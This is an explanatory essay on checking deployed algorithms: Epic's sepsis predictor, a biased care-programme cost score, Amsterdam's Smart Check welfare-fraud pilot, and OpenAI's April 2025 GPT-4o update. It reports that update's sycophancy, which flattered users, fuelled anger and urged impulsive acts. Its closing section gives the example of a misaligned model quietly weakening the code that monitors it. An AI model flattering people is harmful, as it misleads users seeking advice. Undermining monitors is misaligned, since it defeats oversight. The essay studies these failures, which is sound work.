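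Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance came from this. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from October 2018 to December 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, and checked when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The team then scored the same model three times, each with an earlier cut-off.

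| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered any of the four tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, the ranking was no better than chance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9 per cent of all stays, so picking patients at random would have been right about as often as the alerts.

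Performance fell most, to an AUROC of 0.53, when the team counted only predictions made before the blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis. When the team counted only predictions made before the order for fluids, the AUROC was 0.61, hardly lower than the earlier figure. One would expect this pattern if the score depended on signs of the doctor's suspicion.

Part of the fall may also have happened because an earlier cut-off leaves less information in the record, which would make any model perform worse. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographic details and past visits, with no information about what clinicians had ordered. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. So a good part of the fall in Epic's model probably comes from having to predict earlier,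 and only the rest from losing information about what doctors did.

The method may also have understated both models' performance. It used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours. If the researchers counted those whole stays, as their description suggests but does not state outright, these patients had far more chances to record one high score than patients whose scores stopped counting at the first order. This would help to explain how a model could come out slightly below 0.5.

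Ordering a test is also only an imperfect sign that a doctor has recognised sepsis. Hospitals have reason to order lactate tests early because a federal quality measure rewards prompt sepsis care, and a doctor who orders one may still be unsure, in which case an alert could help them decide. Even so, the study undermines the main reason for having the model. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor and co-author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) that doctors still miss many patients with sepsis. A warning would matter most for those patients, but their records contain no earlier suspicion for the software to detect.

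### Whether the alerts helped patients anyway

In response to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the same model had cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44 per cent and had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without giving more of them (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

The mortality figure comes from a comparison of one hospital system before and after it introduced the alerts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study highly prone to bias. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis patients, and a hospital is likely to diagnose milder cases during a sepsis campaign, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve.

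The antibiotic figure probably has better support. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial in its emergency department in which alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors and nurses. Patients whose care teams saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients did not get antibiotics sooner, so the benefit may depend on how a hospital uses the alert.

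If the Cleveland result holds, a mediocre detector seems to have sped up treatment there, whereas a good one in Copenhagen barely changed what dispatchers did. Perhaps alerting a pharmacist gets the drug to the patient sooner even when the doctor already suspects sepsis. Neither Michigan study could have detected this, because both measured how accurate the scores were, not the effect of showing them to anyone.

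### The redesigned model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, the company said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. This may be true, although the definition appeared in 2016 and Epic released the model in 2018.

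Version 2 replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Three evaluations from 2026 give a fairly good picture of it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, including Michigan's and MetroHealth. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version, running silently on the same patients, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. The team also repeated the 2024 test, counting only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new version's range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, so it passes the test that the old one failed. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before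 clinicians acted, depending on the site.

False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. That threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overload its staff with alerts.

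Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing clinicians the scores. Across 198,494 visits, its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. But 68 per cent of these were emergency visits by people who then went home, most of whom are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where sepsis is harder to distinguish, the AUROC was 0.75.

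They report no significant loss of performance before treatment began, but their results depended on where they cut off predictions. Stopping at the first order for a culture or antibiotics made little difference, while stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the remaining patients were sicker and harder to rank. Leakage therefore need not be the cause, though the new model's inputs still include medicines and procedures.

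The third evaluation suggests that the good results depend partly on how performance is measured. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 visits to the Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, using the general version without local training. When they took each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per correct one rose to 24. Nurses handle alerts one at a time, so the second count is closer to their experience.

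Tuttle and colleagues also tested a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after one appears. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this kind of muting. At Tufts it reduced the AUROC to 0.53, apparently because an early false alarm could mute a later, correct alert.

Clinicians' actions also affect which patients are classed as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, a patient counts as a case only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If the software flags a patient whose sepsis nobody recognises, the study records a false alarm, although that would be the most useful kind of alert. An alert can also prompt the orders that make a patient count as a case, and so be scored as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed level after the switch. The definition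 may also date the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met Sepsis-3.

None of the three evaluations measured whether version 2 saves lives. Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, but in August 2025, three years after its release, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 and 95 used version 2.

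### A score that predicted the wrong thing

The sepsis model performed badly on the task its users cared about, while the care-programme score did its assigned task well but caused harm because of what that task was.

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to find candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They do not name the product, but a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum.

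The hospital automatically put forward patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help. The software calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, higher blood pressure, more kidney damage and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

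The developers had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The software therefore nearly met the calibration standard that the makers of COMPAS used to defend their reoffending score.

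But cost measures the care people receive, which may be less than they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to possible causes including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when the doctor was Black.

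An accurate prediction can produce an unfair ranking, as an invented example shows. Ann and Beth have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Ann lives near a clinic and sees her specialists regularly, so her care cost $9,000 last year. Beth works shifts, lives two bus rides away and often misses appointments, so her care cost $6,000. A model predicts next year's cost as $1,000 plus 90% of last year's, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000.

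- Ann: $1,000 + 0.9 × $9,000 = $9,100, so she gets a place.
- Beth: $1,000 + 0.9 × $6,000 = $6,400, so she does not.

The next year, Ann's care costs about $9,100 and Beth's about $6,400, and an auditor who checks the predictions against the bills finds nothing wrong. If Beth then develops a fifth condition that adds $1,800 to her annual bills, her predicted cost becomes $1,000 + 0.9 × $7,800 = $8,020, and she just qualifies. She has to become sicker than Ann to get the same help. Removing race from the inputs would make no difference, because her past spending already reflects the disadvantage.

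In the engineers' terms, the score passed verification but failed validation. Still, the manufacturer had sensible reasons for predicting cost. Programmes of this kind aim partly to save money, sicker people generally cost more, and insurers have complete records of costs. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

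### Replacing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, but each predicted something different. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers tested each model on patients it had not been trained on. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The share for avoidable cost was between the two.

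The change made the scores worse at finding expensive patients, which would matter to a health system that mainly wants to control its spending. The top group picked by the cost model accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending, against 12.1 per cent for the group picked by chronic conditions.

The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically referred patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. They used the illnesses that patients turned out to have that year, which no software could know in advance. The 46.5 per cent figure therefore measures the unfairness, and 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new target would achieve.

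The new target, a count of recorded conditions, may still understate the needs of the patients whom the cost score disadvantaged. A condition enters the record only after diagnosis, and people who see doctors less often are likely to have more undiagnosed illness. Neither target measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Health systems assume that the neediest patients gain the most, and the study uses the same assumption.

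Doctors made the final choice for most patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. If doctors had instead picked the patients in each band who were predicted to have the most chronic conditions, 26.9 per cent would have been Black.

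In October 2019, after the study appeared, New York's Department of Financial Services and Department of Health wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, and opened an inquiry into Impact Pro. According to the health research foundation NIHCM, the researchers offered to help organisations remove bias from such scores free of charge. It is unclear how many health systems accepted the offer, or how many still rank patients by predicted cost.

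### What the reviewers needed, and what a test before sale could have found

Both groups of reviewers depended more on a hospital than on a vendor. The Michigan researchers worked at an institution that had bought Epic's software, so they had its stored scores, the time of every order and the later course of each patient's illness, and did not need to inspect the model. Obermeyer and colleagues explained the disparity as well as detecting it, which required knowing what the software was predicting. Their data included the software's inputs and target, along with laboratory results and patients' race. An outsider who could only submit made-up patients and read the scores would have learned none of this.

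Most of these faults were present at release, although they came to light during use. Kamran and colleagues used old timestamped records, so Epic or a certifier could have run the same analysis before the first sale, using records from a hospital that had not supplied the training data. Comparing how ill patients of different races were at the same care score would have exposed that tool's problem just as easily, provided the manufacturer could obtain data on race.

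A certifier would have found the faults in these tools only if it had thought to look for them. The sepsis model performed respectably when tested against billing codes, and the care score did well on the measure the actuaries had chosen. A certificate based on either test would have been accurate but of little use, because the test criteria contained the same mistake as the product. The outside reviewers had an advantage because they started from what doctors and patients needed the tools to do.

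Other findings did depend on the tools being in use. No test on old records could have shown that sending alerts to pharmacists might speed up treatment, or that doctors would barely correct the racial disparity in the care score. Certification has since become even harder, because each hospital that retrains version 2 of the sepsis model locally ends up with a slightly different product. Nobody knows how well each product performs until someone tests it on that hospital's patients.

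## Amsterdam: a welfare-fraud model checked before release and stopped after a pilot

Outsiders discovered the racial gap in the American care score only after health systems had begun relying on it. Amsterdam tried to find such faults in advance. Before the city used its own model, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate, it tested the model for bias, changed it when the tests found bias, and consulted experts and welfare clients. The model still treated groups unequally in a 2023 pilot on live applications, and the city dropped it.

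Amsterdam built Smart Check for its own use, so it was both manufacturer and deployer, and there was no sale to certify. Most of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists the model, its code and its documentation, but data protection law kept it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote tests, which officials ran on the real data before sending back the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, says this required trust. The journalists saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a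 public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector AI in actual use are still comparatively rare.

### What the city hoped to improve

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send anything suspicious to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank records, call the applicant in or turn up at their home, and the investigation can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, supplied for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

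The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection, send fewer people to the investigators and be right about a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. According to internal documents, the model was expected to spare up to 125 people debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

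Officials also had recent scandals in mind. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a scorecard that treated gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

### Inputs, tests and a correction

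Smart Check scored each application on 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged scores above 0.56. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each input adds to the score. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal treatment, as with race in the care score.

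The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city says it consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam. Sennay Ghebreab of the lab warns that if caseworkers had been wrong more often about one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag that group more.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. They wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias.

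The developers corrected only for nationality. They reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others when the model learned. Among people who had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among people who had not, they did the reverse. Characteristics common among non-Western applicants therefore added less to the score. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities nearly disappeared. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved extra scrutiny.

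Amsterdam said in Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public register of government algorithms, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected applications better than staff did. However, CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* reports that an earlier study at the city, done in 2020 by a researcher named Goedhart, compared fairness methods and concluded that they do not always work as promised.

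### The fairness measure

To measure wrongful flags, the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. Lighthouse Reports compares this measure with three alternatives for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
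| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of people who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The measures give different results because about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch people in these data merited investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch (author's own calculation).

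The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because officials need to follow up only the people they flag. For the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

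But groups with equal false positive shares can still face unequal risks. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group in these data, a non-Dutch person who had done nothing wrong would have had a 37 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 28 per cent for a Dutch person (author's own calculation). This gap shrinks when few people in either group merit investigation, as is likely among ordinary applicants. The measure also ignores the cases a model misses and sets no limit on total wrongful flags, so a city could equalise the shares by wrongly flagging more people in the favoured group. And it counts every needless investigation the same, whether it delays money for someone with savings or someone behind on the rent.

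The measure also protects only the groups that somebody thinks to compare. The city did not compare parents with other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened an existing gap between full-time parents and the rest. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

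In Amsterdam, the gap in the false discovery rate grew as the gap in false positives shrank. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. As with COMPAS, a model that makes some false accusations cannot equalise every measure when the groups' underlying rates differ. But narrowing one gap does not necessarily widen another, and a more accurate model might narrow several.

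### Outside advice and the objections of welfare clients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. Welfare clients had a say through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included clients and representatives of interest groups.

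City staff presented the plan to this council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it considered inputs such as year of birth discriminatory and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. It also thought the intrusion into privacy was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. "Everyone was against it," recalled Anke van der Vliet, a member who has campaigned for welfare clients for decades.

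The developers dropped age and some other inputs. The city's own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), credits the council with valuable input on the model's design and use. The council did influence the design, but its main advice was not to use the model at all, and the city went ahead with the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* distinguishes taking part in design from taking part in the decision, and asks officials to be clear from the start about what they will do with people's input. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have backed the project, because its members feared another scandal. If he is right, no change to the inputs could have answered their objection.

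Elected councillors had little influence at this stage either. They heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council without asking for its approval.

The Participation Council no longer exists. The city's executive proposed abolishing it in December 2023, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). This was weeks after the model was stopped, but there is no sign that the two are connected. Amsterdam now has an advisory council on the welfare law. It has at most twelve seats, and at least six are reserved for clients or representatives of their organisations, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025).

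### The live pilot

A limited pilot is a step between review before release and full use, in which the system handles real cases for a set period and the owner then decides whether to continue. Amsterdam's pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the exact dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. A flag could now lead to a real investigation. One enforcement employee first checked whether the flagged application deserved a closer look, another investigated it if so, and an official from a different department made the final decision.

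It is less clear whether caseworkers screened the same applications independently. The Pulitzer Center article says a human also reviewed each one, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old selection. Both may be right, because the Algorithm Register entry says staff checked the flagged applications and could still refer unflagged ones for investigation. If nobody made a separate selection, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' past results, and any change in the applicants would distort the comparison.

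According to the journalists, the model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' were. The bias had also reversed.

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men, much as before |
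| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Smart Check now erred in the same direction as the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on.

The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts contradict each other on performance, and the journalists' is better documented because they published their data and code. Both could be right about bias. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22 per cent higher, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15 times in 100 (author's own calculation). If it had wrongly flagged twice as many in each group, the same percentage gap would be much less likely to arise by chance.

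Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. He had required certainty that the model would not discriminate unintentionally, and de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wouldn't. A pilot of this size could hardly have provided that certainty, and the caseworkers would not have met the standard either. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

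### Why the correction did not last

Reweighting can make a model treat groups equally on past cases, but whether that holds for new applicants depends on how closely they resemble those cases. Smart Check was trained only on data about people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

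An invented example shows how a model could pass the city's test and still wrongly flag one group more often. A reweighted model flags everyone with five or more past addresses. The records of past investigations cover 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch people, and the model wrongly flags 5 in each group, so it passes. But the records include few Dutch people who had moved often, because caseworkers rarely investigated them for that alone. The model then screens every new applicant, including people caseworkers would not have investigated. Among applicants who have done nothing wrong, one in five Dutch people and one in ten others have five or more past addresses, so the model wrongly flags Dutch applicants at twice the rate.

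| | Past cases, each group | New Dutch applicants | New non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Merit investigation | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 42 | 42 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 186 | 93 |
| False positive share | 5% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| False discovery rate | 14% | 82% | 69% |

The model has not changed and still catches 60 per cent of true cases in each group, but it now wrongly flags Dutch applicants twice as often as other applicants, and most of its flags are wrong.

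Lighthouse Reports thinks that Smart Check's threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The corrected model seems to have looked fair on the applications from 2021 and 2022 as well, so the choice of past cases probably doesn't fully explain the reversal. The applicants may have changed by 2023, which would be a form of drift, or some groups may have been too small to give a stable result. The bias between men and women also reversed, although the developers had not tried to correct it, which suggests that reweighting was not the only cause.

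### Whether the city should have tried it

The project's defenders saw it as a sensible experiment. De Koning praised the city for testing whether the model worked without insisting that it must. The model did not work, and the city stopped within months. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, argues that any solution will take trial and error, including mistakes. De Koning and others on the team still wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that ending it meant going back to caseworkers, who have biases of their own.

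De Zwart thinks the city applied every tool of responsible AI to a fundamentally bad idea. In November 2023 he advised it to stop, because the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. He suggested the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Van der Vliet said a discriminatory system was one of the Participation Council's fears. She says the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too, so pointing to the caseworkers' bias does not answer her.

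Amnesty International opposes such systems in general. In a Dutch briefing, it called it practically impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination (Amnesty International, 2023). In June 2026 it demanded a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and an immediate halt until the ban takes effect, van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International* for the magazine Binnenlands Bestuur. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

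The pilot revealed a fault that the earlier tests had missed, and the city acted on it. But the city could probably have found that fault without live investigations. It could have had the model score the 2023 applications while caseworkers kept making the selection, and then had investigators recheck the flagged ones without consequences, as they had done before. The city needed a live trial only to learn how staff would respond to the flags, and their response was not what ended the project. So even someone who accepts trying a system on people to learn about it could object to this pilot.

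Ending Smart Check left the caseworkers' bias in place. Groot Wassink wrote to the city council in 2024 that the city could not eliminate bias, because everyone has some (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*). He announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often people whom nobody suspects have made mistakes, which records of past investigations cannot. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

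## General-purpose chatbots: a withdrawn update and an outside review of risk claims

Amsterdam's developers could test Smart Check against the one task they had built it for, but a general-purpose model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no single task. It can draft letters, write software and answer someone who is thinking of leaving a marriage, so its developer cannot state an intended purpose narrow enough to test in full. In most places such a model can be released without approval, although a company that builds one into a medical device may need authorization for that device. The developer tests the model before release, and outsiders mostly examine it, or the developer's claims about it, afterwards.

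### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. An update in late April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or excessive agreement. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

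The cause was probably how OpenAI scored answers during training. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

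An invented example shows how training changes that look harmless separately can together favor flattery. A user shows the model a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two training changes each add 0.3 to the weight on approval, which was previously zero. A test of either change alone would show the honest answer scoring higher, 0.95 to 0.87, but with both changes the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

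OpenAI put the combined update through its usual checks.

| Check before release | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the company's published principles | Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off |
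| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| A/B test, which compares two versions on real users | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the pre-release checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers noticed a change in tone and style but did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

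The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI thinks helped push the model towards it. The actuaries' test of the American care-programme score had a similar flaw.

### Four days in use

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff spent the next two days watching early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. OpenAI does not say which evidence convinced them. Users had been posting examples of the model's absurd praise on social media, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly acknowledged the problem that Sunday.

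Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act faster than most manufacturers of the other systems could have, because it ran the model on its own servers and could replace it for everyone. Many health care organisations, by contrast, kept Epic's first sepsis model long after its replacement came out.

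OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It also conceded that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A fuller account in May described changes to the release process. OpenAI was adding tests for sycophancy, and it promised to stop a release over personality, deception or unreliability even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It would sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It would also announce subtle changes, which it had not done properly in April because it expected users to notice little difference.

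This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which made the mistake. The company did not publish the test scores or the number of people in the A/B test, and it did not estimate how many users received harmful advice. The account is still unusually useful because OpenAI admits that staff had a warning and overruled it. A test before release could also have caught the fault, since OpenAI already knew about sycophancy.

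Use revealed a change that OpenAI had not planned for. The company wrote that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. This change in use is a form of drift. A slightly too agreeable model does little damage when it helps with spreadsheets, but it can do a good deal of damage when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

### The removal of GPT-4o itself

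Reversing the April update returned users to a version they already knew, but on 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Users protested within hours. Some had arranged their work around the older model, and others wrote that they had lost a friend or confidant and that GPT-5 seemed cold. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, who had it again within a week. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

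In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

By then several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had deepened a relative's delusions or encouraged a suicide. OpenAI disputes that it is responsible. The qualities that made some people grieve for the model may be the same ones these families blame, and counting satisfied users cannot distinguish comfort from harm. Users' dependence on the model gave OpenAI a moral reason not to withdraw it abruptly, but a reviewer would also have needed to investigate that dependence.

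### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

OpenAI investigated its own error, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let an outside body examine its reasoning about a much larger danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July 2026. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. For example, a misaligned model that helps write a company's software might quietly weaken the code meant to monitor it.

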